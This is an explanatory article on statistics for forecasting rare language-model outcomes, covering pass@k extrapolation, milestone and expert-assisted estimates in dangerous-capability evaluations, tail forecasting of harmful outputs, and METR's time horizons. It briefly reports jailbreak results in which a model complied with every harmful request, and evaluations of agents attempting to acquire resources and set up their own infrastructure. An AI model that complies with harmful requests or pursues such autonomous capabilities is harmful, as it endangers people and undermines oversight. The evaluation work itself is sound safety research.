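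Schaeffer and colleagues found a real exception of this kind in data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. For most of the models tested on 159 such requests, success over repeated attempts followed a power law. Llama 3 8B complied with every request within the attempts allowed, so no very hard requests slowed the decline in its failure rate, which fell faster than a power law. They suspect that power laws are common in published results partly because benchmark designers choose to include a range of difficulties, and partly because researchers like to report power laws.

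### What a run of failures can rule out

A small number of attempts gives the worst measurements of the tasks that matter most for a forecast at large $k$. In the Beta(0.3, 2.7) example, about a quarter of the tasks have a success probability below 0.3%, and they account for over 99% of the failures that remain after 1,000 attempts. But if the evaluator makes only ten attempts per task, 61% of the tasks will have no successes. (*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that this share comes from the same formula as the failure rate.) The tasks with no successes include some that the model would solve in the next 20 attempts and others that it wouldn't solve in 20,000, and the evaluator can't tell from the data which are which.

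A task with no success in $n$ attempts gives only an upper bound on $p$. The usual 95% bound is the value at which $n$ straight failures would happen 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The exact upper bound on the success probability is 0.26 after ten failed attempts and 0.03 after 100. Ten failures therefore don't exclude a success probability of 0.1, at which ten attempts would all fail 35% of the time. At that probability, 100 attempts would produce at least one success 99.997% of the time, so after ten failures the task's pass@100 could be 0 or almost 1.

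Even 10,000 attempts leave some of this uncertainty. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) calculates the model's failure rate at 1,000 attempts in two ways. Treating the 87 problems as impossible gives 71.3%. Adding half a success and half a failure to every problem's record, a standard correction for small counts, gives 67.8%.

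Most evaluators sample far fewer attempts than this. *Guided-RLVR* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, uses 128 attempts per problem on the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions and 16 on MATH. Any pass@1000 estimate from so few attempts is an extrapolation.

### Straight lines on log axes

The simplest way to extrapolate is to plot pass@k on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems with this. Ordinary regression assumes that the points on the plot are independent and equally noisy, but estimates of pass@5 and pass@10 from the same attempts are neither. The task set may not follow a power law at all. Even if it does, the law holds only for large $k$, where the evaluator has no data.

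The choice of what to plot also affects the extrapolation. The next table shows three extrapolations for the earlier Beta(0.3, 2.7) example, each a line through the true, noise-free values at one and ten attempts.

| Quantity plotted against k on log axes | Forecast pass@100 | Forecast pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 153% | 597% |
| Failure rate, 1 − pass@k | 59% | 72% |
| −ln(pass@k), as in Brown and colleagues | 68% | 86% |
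| True value | 68% | 84% |

In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, the straight line did very badly and often predicted pass rates above 100%. But the equation in their paper is for a line through pass@k itself, as in the first row. Brown and colleagues' curve can never exceed 100%, so these tests don't show how well it would have done.

### Fitting the distribution of difficulty

The alternative is to estimate the distribution of success probabilities and calculate pass@k from it. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted tasks into bins by observed success rate, with tasks that had no successes in the lowest bin, and fitted a distribution to the number in each bin. On synthetic data, where they knew the true exponent, their estimates had about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit. Kazdan and colleagues, including Schaeffer, later found that the binning put too many tasks at the hard end,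 so the method consistently underestimated pass@k for large $k$.

They replaced the bins with a beta-binomial model. It assumes that each task's success probability comes from a Beta distribution and that the number of successes then follows the usual binomial probabilities. If $B$ is the beta function, $B(x,y)=\int_0^1 p^{x-1}(1-p)^{y-1}dp$, the probability of $s$ successes in $n$ attempts is

$$\binom{n}{s}\frac{B(a+s,\;b+n-s)}{B(a,b)}.$$

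The evaluator finds the $a$ and $b$ that maximize the likelihood over all tasks and puts them into the formula for the failure rate. A task with no successes needs no special treatment because the model includes the probability of that result. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits the same kind of model to ten attempts per question.

Kazdan and colleagues give exact errors only for synthetic data. They drew 64 success probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, made four attempts per task, and predicted pass@1000. The beta-binomial forecast had a mean squared error of 0.000017, or a typical error of 0.4 percentage points. The binned method's typical error was 17 points. The test is easy for the beta-binomial because an even spread is a Beta distribution. The true pass@1000 is also about 99.9%, so always predicting 100% would have done about as well.

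Kazdan and colleagues ran a more informative test on real data, comparing each forecast with the result of 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Their method was the most accurate in nearly all cases. For some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was less than a third of theirs. But their method also distributed its attempts differently, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the beta-binomial.

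### Spending attempts on the hard tasks

Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. Every task therefore gets one attempt before any gets a second. After that, a solved task gets no more attempts until all the others have a success too, so most of the budget goes to the hard tasks.

This makes sense for large $k$, because it hardly matters whether a task has a success probability of 0.25 or 0.75 when the model gets 1,000 attempts. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues show that the best number of attempts for a task is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}}$. That number is largest at $p = 1/(2k)$, or 0.0005 for pass@1000. An evaluator doesn't know $p$ in advance, but the rule roughly matches this allocation.

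Simple averages can mislead when earlier results determine how many attempts each task gets. If an evaluator stops at the first success, a task with a success probability of 0.1 will have an average observed success rate of 0.26, because a success on the first attempt counts as 100%. The jailbreaking data that Schaeffer and colleagues used came from a procedure of this kind, and they suspect that this is why their two methods of estimating the exponent agreed less well on those data than on MATH. The beta-binomial fit avoids the problem as long as the choice of the next task depends only on results so far. That choice then adds a factor to the likelihood that doesn't involve $a$ or $b$, so the best-fitting values stay the same.

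In the synthetic test with 64 tasks, allocating attempts adaptively reduced the typical error from 0.4 to 0.2 points for the beta-binomial method and from 17 to 5 points for the binned method. In other simulations, it helped most when a few tasks were very hard and many were easy. It helped little when most tasks were hard, because few were easy enough to free up attempts for the rest. Kazdan and colleagues say they could not easily isolate the effect on real data.

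Other adaptive rules can leave some tasks untested. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), which estimates a different quantity, warns that on a small budget its rule may skip some prompts, so their contribution to the estimate comes only from the prior. On three of its four benchmarks, the rule had selected every prompt by the time the total number of attempts reached twice the number of prompts.

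### What more tasks cannot fix

Singh and Singh show that all these forecasts depend on an assumption that evaluators can't check with the data. With $n$ attempts at each of many tasks, an evaluator can learn the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^n$, but generally nothing more about the distribution of $p$. When $k$ is greater than $n$, pass@k also depends on the averages of higher powers, up to $p^k$, so two sets of tasks can produce exactly the same results but have different values of pass@k.

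Two sets of tasks can give the same results with three attempts per task but different results with more. In one set, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In another, half the tasks have a probability of 0.211 and half have 0.789. After three attempts, each possible number of successes, from zero to three, occurs on a quarter of the tasks in both sets, so an evaluator could not tell the sets apart even with a million tasks. After ten attempts, the share of tasks still unsolved is 9.1% in the first set and 4.7% in the second. After 100 attempts, it is 1% in the first and less than one in ten billion in the second.

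Singh and Singh measured this ambiguity on Brown and colleagues' data. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the results of 16 attempts per task are compatible with any failure rate from 0.09% to 16.8% at 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per task, the range narrows to 6.6% to 6.8%. These ranges assume an unlimited number of tasks, so a real evaluation with 128 tasks would also have sampling error.

They also tested the beta-binomial forecast by fitting it to the results that 64 attempts per task would give, again without sampling error. The reference values in the table come from all 10,000 attempts, with the correction for small counts.

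| Model and task set | Reference failure rate at k = 1,000 | Beta-binomial forecast | Forecast ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.6% | 8.7% | 1.33 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.0% | 4.3% | 1.43 |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 68.1% | 72.3% | 1.06 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.001% | 0.005 |

On GSM8K the forecast is too low by a factor of about 200, or at least 85 after allowing for uncertainty in the reference. The error comes from a single problem, which Llama-3-70B solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, while its success rate on all the others was above 20%. A smooth distribution that fits the 126 easier problems assigns almost no probability to such an outlier. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* allows for mixtures of several Beta distributions, which could in principle represent the outlier, but its selection criterion selected a single Beta in 95% of its fits to repeated attempts.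 A few attempts per task will rarely reveal a second group of tasks, so this result doesn't show that a single Beta is correct.

The importance of the GSM8K error depends on how the forecast is used. The forecast of pass@1000 is off by only 0.2 percentage points, less than the 2-point error for the 8B model on MATH. But a developer who wanted to know how many harmful requests a model would still refuse after 1,000 attempts would need the failure rate, where a 200-fold error would be serious.

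Singh and Singh recommend making at least $k$ attempts per task where possible. When $k$ exceeds the number of attempts per task, they recommend reporting the full range of values compatible with the results alongside any forecast from a fitted model. Extra tasks make the observed counts more precise, but only extra attempts per task narrow that range. For a single task with no successes, the counts establish only the $3/n$ bound, and a better estimate requires information from within the attempts, such as which steps of the task the model completed.

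## Successes too rare to observe: the milestone and expert-assisted methods

Google DeepMind tested whether agents built on its Gemini 1.0 models could carry out dangerous tasks, such as acquiring resources or setting up their own infrastructure. The agents almost never completed a whole task, so counting successes gave an estimate of zero. By the $3/n$ bound, showing directly that the success probability is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a success.

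In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues used two methods that don't require an agent to complete the whole task. The milestone method combines success rates from separate stages of the task. When an agent couldn't get through the stages, they used the expert best-of-N method. A person guided the agent, and the researchers calculated its probability of success from how much help it needed.

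### Multiplying stage success rates

The milestone method assumes that an agent can complete the task only by passing certain milestones in a fixed order. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, it must download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. The evaluator starts the agent several times at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier stages already complete. Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions to prepare these starting points, and made ten attempts at each stage. If $p_i$ is the chance of passing stage $i$ once the earlier ones are complete, the chance of completing a task with $n$ stages is

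$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

The evaluator estimates each $p_i$ by the share of attempts that passed, and multiplies.

Suppose a task has five stages, each with a success rate of 0.3. The success rate for the whole task is the product, $0.3^5 = 0.0024$, or one success in 412 complete runs on average. A hundred complete runs would have a 78% chance of producing no successes, and it would take about 1,230 for a 95% chance of at least one. With a hundred attempts at each stage, the evaluator would see about 30 successes per stage and could estimate each stage's success rate fairly well.

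As Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, the product has a variance no larger than that of a direct count with the same number of attempts. With $N$ independent attempts at each stage, the variance of the product, divided by $p^2$, is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\frac{1-p_i}{Np_i}\right)-1,$$

compared with $(1-p)/(Np)$ for $N$ complete runs. For $N = 100$ in the example, the standard deviation is 35% of the true value for the product and 203% for the direct count. If the stages are equally long, the two cost about the same. An evaluator who stopped each direct run at its first failed stage could afford about 350 runs instead of 100, but only about three of them would reach the fifth stage, and the standard deviation would still be 108%.

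Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian version, with a uniform prior on each stage's success rate, and reported the upper end of a 97.5% credible interval for the product of those rates. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, describe the result for a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Two Gemini models each failed all ten unguided attempts at every stage, which gave an upper bound below 1 in 2,700. With the same prior, forty failures at the whole task would give a much looser bound of 8.6%.

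Most of that difference comes from the assumption that stage probabilities multiply. The posterior mean after forty failures is 1 in 42 if the evaluator treats the task as a single stage, 1 in 484 with two stages and twenty failures at each, and 1 in 20,736 with four stages and ten failures at each. An evaluator can therefore lower the estimate by dividing the task more finely, even if the agent never passes a stage. Reporting progress without multiplying avoids this. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, counts the steps an agent completes on a simulated network.

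### Turning expert help into a probability

In the expert best-of-N method, the model proposes $N$ possible actions each time the agent is due to act. The evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model, and a human expert picks the first one that looks likely to make progress. If that is number $i$ on the list, the method charges $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help. Each bit halves the estimated success probability, so the estimate for a run with $k$ actions is

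$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

Picking the first action on the list multiplies the estimate by 1/2, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12. These factors sum to 1 over all positions, so they can serve as a prior for where the right action will be. If the expert picks actions 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2 in a five-action run, the estimate is 1/576, or 0.17%.

### Ten tasks with measurable success rates

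Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on tasks that agents complete often enough to measure the success rate by counting successes. They chose ten tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which favors the milestone method. They used GPT-4o for six tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 for four. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each stage. Unlike Phuong and colleagues, they started each later stage from a randomly chosen run in which the model had passed the previous stage.

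The complete runs were graded in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to submit the correct value at every milestone, in order. Outcome grading counted only the final answer, which is usually all that counts in practice.

| Task | Stages | Strict grading | Outcome grading | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 2 | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
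| Debug a script | 2 | 30% | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20% | 25% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72% | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 3 | 38% | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 5 | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Food sales data | 2 | 73% | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 3 | 27% | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
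| Repeated doubling | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Average | | 46.1% | 58.2% | 44.4% | 3.0% |

Under strict grading, the milestone estimates agree well with the measured rates, and only the first task's measured rate falls outside its 97.5% interval. Under outcome grading, the milestone estimate is too low on all ten tasks, by 13.8 points on average, and seven of the measured rates fall outside their intervals. Two of those seven, marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, miss by less than 2 points, which could be chance because the measured rates come from only 100 runs. The errors of 40 points on the scavenger hunt and 35 on freon volume are far too large to be chance.

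The expert-assisted estimates are much worse. They are too low on every task and bear little relation to the measured rates. Højmark and colleagues made only three expert-assisted runs per task, but the shortfall is too consistent to be explained by the small sample. They also left failed runs out of the average, which can only have raised the estimates.

The test provides less evidence about rare successes, which are the reason for using these methods. Only one of the ten tasks had a success rate below 20%. For that task, the milestone method estimated a rate of 0.1%, while 100 runs produced one success under strict grading and three under outcome grading. If the true rate were 0.1%, 100 runs would produce at least one success about 10% of the time, so the single success could be due to chance, but the three successes are harder to explain that way.

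### Successes that bypass a milestone

Most of the milestone method's error comes from successful runs that didn't follow the prescribed stages. Moving from strict to outcome grading raises the average success rate by 12.1 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 13.8-point shortfall. On the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 100 runs reached the right final answer without correctly submitting every intermediate value.

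The error can be proportionally larger when success is rare. In the five-stage example, suppose the agent also has a 1% chance of finishing by a route that the evaluator didn't foresee. Its true success probability is then about 1.2%, five times the product. More attempts per stage would only narrow the interval around 0.24%, so its upper end is not a safe upper limit on what the agent can do. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow with task complexity. An agent that debugs a large program, for instance, may be able to fix the faults in several orders.

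### Stages that affect each other

The product also depends on where the stage attempts start. A human-written solution may be tidier than the agent's own work, which makes the next stage easier, or unfamiliar to the agent, which makes it harder. On the task of modifying a program twice, only seven of the 100 first-stage attempts passed, so every second-stage attempt started from one of those seven solutions, most of which were poor. When the same team started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the milestone estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%.

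The error can be larger still when the same cause affects every stage. Suppose an agent adopts a good strategy at random in 30% of its runs, and passes all five stages with it and none without it. If every stage attempt starts afresh from a prepared state, the measured success rate will be 0.3 for each stage and the product will be 0.0024. The true success probability is 0.3, more than a hundred times higher. Starting from the agent's own successful runs would fix this if the saved state included the strategy, because the later stages would then have success rates of 1.

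An agent working on the whole task can also go back and correct an earlier mistake. In *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in scientific imaging, Claude Opus 4.6 failed separate tests of both its plan and its code on 22 tasks, but completed 3 of them when it worked on the whole task. It passed both tests on another 7 tasks and completed only 5 of those. A model can therefore do each part and still fail the whole, which *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) calls a "composition gap" in mathematical reasoning.

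Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is more reliable when the steps are uniform and the agent can't skip any. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the success rate on a random subset of steps to project success on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and reports that the error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks grew. Even then, the estimate has to be extremely precise, because one error per million steps gives a 37% chance of a perfect million-step run and two give only 14%.

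### The wrong weight for expert help

Expert guidance resembles importance sampling, a standard method in which the evaluator makes a rare event more common and then multiplies each result by a weight to undo the change. The correct weight for an action is its probability under the model alone divided by its probability with the expert's help. If the expert chose at random among the helpful proposals, this weight would equal the share of proposals that are helpful. With 15 helpful proposals out of 16, it would be about 0.94.

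The expert best-of-N method never gives an action a weight above 1/2, so it can underestimate how often a model succeeds. In the repeated-doubling task, the model repeatedly doubles a number and submits it, succeeding 96% of the time. Eight actions at the maximum weight give $(1/2)^8 = 0.4\%$, which matches the estimate in the table. In principle, the method can also overestimate success. If only 1 proposal in 16 is helpful but happens to be first on the list, the method gives it a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/16.

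Recalibrating the final number can't solve this. Højmark and colleagues point out that an evaluator could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", and each step would add at least one bit while hardly changing the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task would have as many bits as a hard one.

### What forty failures can rule out

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the forty failures on "Implement paper" to estimate an upper limit on the chance that an agent completes the task if it keeps trying. The limit depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, they can say with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task within 185 stage attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, they can say the same for only 10 stage attempts.

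If an agent has a small success probability $p$ at each of four stages and loses its progress when it fails, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of getting them within $B$ attempts is about $Bp^4$. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is about $(Bp)^4/24$, which grows much faster with $B$.

Both limits assume that the agent can't skip a stage and that its chance of passing one never exceeds the tested rate, whatever happened earlier. These assumptions rule out a shared cause like the lucky strategy above, and the forty failures provide no way to check them.

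### Thresholds that no success can skip

Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from rare-event simulation. One of these, multilevel splitting, also multiplies conditional probabilities, but it replaces milestones with rising thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ on a score $s$:

$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

Any outcome above the highest threshold is also above all the others, so no success can bypass a stage.

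In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) adapted splitting to estimate how often small language models would choose a particular next token, with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion. Existing methods that search for suitable inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the strongest alternative on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. The alternative could score better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

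*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies rising thresholds to larger models, including two frontier models, to estimate how often prompts cause severe resource consumption. The amount consumed is a natural score. Agent tasks are often graded only pass or fail, so an evaluator would first have to find a score that shows how close a failed attempt came to passing.

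### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study the related problem that a model may handle a thousand test queries safely yet produce harmful output for one of the next hundred thousand. They estimate the probability $p$ that each test query produces the behavior and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ falls roughly linearly as $\psi$ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

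On this line, $-\ln Q(n)$ is a power law in $n$, where $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Brown and colleagues fitted the same form to coverage. Suppose $Q(100)$ is $10^{-8}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and under a power law it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast is therefore $10^{-4.5}$ for $Q(10{,}000)$ and about $10^{-3.4}$, or 0.04%, for $Q(100{,}000)$.

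Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against results on much larger sets of queries, and compared them with forecasts from a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. The table shows the average error for harmful requests in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Test queries | Line through top ten | Log-normal |
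|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 100 to 1,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 1,000 | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest probability, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal, so its bias is in the safer direction.

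That bias can reverse on other data. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that random noise in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high, while a curve in the tail can push it either way. A rare type of query that is missing from the test set makes the forecast too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested when predicting the highest probability of a response beginning with an offensive word.

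*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a reliable forecast from 30% of 7,725 queries to the other 70%. But the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, so this was a much easier test than the hundredfold extrapolations of Jones and colleagues. If the common queries carry little information about the rare ones, no method that uses only the common ones can forecast the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In a game in which the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

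## Fifty or eighty per cent success: METR's time horizon

A percentage score is hard to interpret when the tasks range from trivial to very long. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead sorts tasks by how long they take a skilled person and reports the task length at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

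The choice of success rate greatly changes the measured time horizon. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both figures come from the same runs.

### From pass or fail to a horizon

METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026). The tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks and take people from a second to 30 hours. In one of the shortest, the model has to pick out which of four file names is a shell script. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it has to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. METR estimates the lengths of the other tasks, and both the measured and the estimated lengths contain errors.

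Each model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then assumes that the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

On a logarithmic time axis this is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from 1 to 0. At $t = h$ the success rate is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$, so halving the length of a task doubles the odds if $\beta$ is 1 and multiplies them by about 1.5 if $\beta$ is 0.6.

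METR fits each model separately, choosing the $h$ and $\beta$ that maximize

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[S\ln p + (1-S)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

where $S$ is the model's observed success rate on the task. The weight $w$ is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a task with no relatives, rather than 16 times.

Solving the curve for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

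$$p\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The table shows what this means for two models that both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 95% | 38 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 20 seconds |

The second model resembles Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's fit gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These horizons imply a slope of 0.6.

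The logistic shape is an assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats the curve as a convenient form with no basis in a theory of how models solve problems. The shape also ties together the horizons at different success rates. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, January 2026), Thomas Kwa points out that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a model gets better at the very long tasks that it solves 20% of the time, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't become worse at anything.

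METR calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much the horizon could vary by chance. Each round draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. For Opus 4.5, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

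These intervals are wide mainly because a different set of 228 tasks could have given a very different result. Since an unusually easy set would lengthen every model's horizon, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any particular model's horizon. However, every refit uses the same kind of curve, so the intervals don't include uncertainty about its shape.

### How easy tasks can lengthen a horizon

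*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published by METR in March 2026 and written by the statistician Alexander Barry, examines how much that shape matters. It begins with a mistake that METR had just corrected. Until 3 March, the fitting code used regularization, a technique for keeping estimates from becoming extreme. The code subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$, which made every curve too flat.

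A flatter curve can lengthen or shorten the 50% horizon, depending on the model. The data constrain the curve most at task lengths where the suite has many tasks. A strong model succeeds on most of those tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, while a weak model fails most of them, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a shorter one. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

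Failures on short tasks, as well as the penalty, also flattened the curves. Barry changed every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

The cause is that the likelihood penalizes a failure more heavily when the predicted success rate is higher. The penalty is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.7, at a predicted success rate of 50%, and $-\ln 0.001$, or 6.9, at 99.9%. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail them, and the large penalties for those failures make the fitted curve flatter. Without those failures, the fitted curve can be steeper, which matches the results on longer tasks better. The next table compares the two curves, using a slope of 0.95 for the altered results,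 which is roughly what the new horizons imply.

| Task length | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, failures under 15 minutes removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The curves cross between five and six hours, where both predict a success rate a little above 60%. Beyond that point the steeper curve is lower, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, which leaves few results on long tasks to constrain the curve. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this experiment, probably because it was the closest to the suite's upper limit.

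Because the measure can fall when a model does better, it is a poor basis for close comparisons. METR could reduce the problem by using a curve that allows for careless mistakes. Barry tried several, including one that caps predicted success at 99.5% and others that follow no fixed formula. Across the methods he considered reasonable, the estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, and many raised the 80% horizon.

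The table gives approximate values for four of the curves, calculated from the percentage changes he reports. The last two columns leave out the 34 tasks that METR has made public.

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50%, all tasks | 80%, all tasks | 50%, private tasks | 80%, private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as METR uses | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 7.2 hours | 51 minutes |
| Logistic with a 99.5% cap | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.0 hours | 58 minutes |
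| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 5.8 hours | 65 minutes |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 7.5 hours | 56 minutes |

Leaving out the public tasks lowers the 50% horizon by 40% under METR's own curve, more than any of these changes to the curve. Leaked answers could explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the tasks, and nearly all the drop comes from a handful of long machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Barry suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

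To find out which curve predicts best, he left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. The logistic curve with one slope for all models had the lowest error by both squared differences and likelihood. METR's curve, the Weibull curve and several others did almost as well. A separate slope for each model can capture real differences between models, but with so few tasks it apparently captures more noise. The shared slope matters for the choice of threshold because it makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for every model.

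### An average task or a random one

The 80% horizon also has two possible meanings. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites a February 2026 reanalysis of METR's data by Jonas Moss that separates them. Moss used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. His model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and he found that they differed greatly. One standard deviation of extra difficulty made a task as hard as one 4.7 times as long.

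The "typical" 80% horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones can raise it.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on the average one-hour task, but one-hour tasks come in two equally common kinds. The log-odds of success are 3 higher on the easy kind, which gives a 99% chance, and 3 lower on the hard kind, which gives 17%. The model's success rate across both kinds is 58%, so its typical 80% horizon is one hour but its marginal 80% horizon is much shorter. If the model had a 50% chance on the average task, its chances on the two kinds would be 95% and 5%, which average 50%, so the two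 definitions agree at 50%.

Moss calculated two 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a typical one of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's own figure was about 15 minutes. Across models, the typical and marginal horizons differed by roughly a factor of ten.

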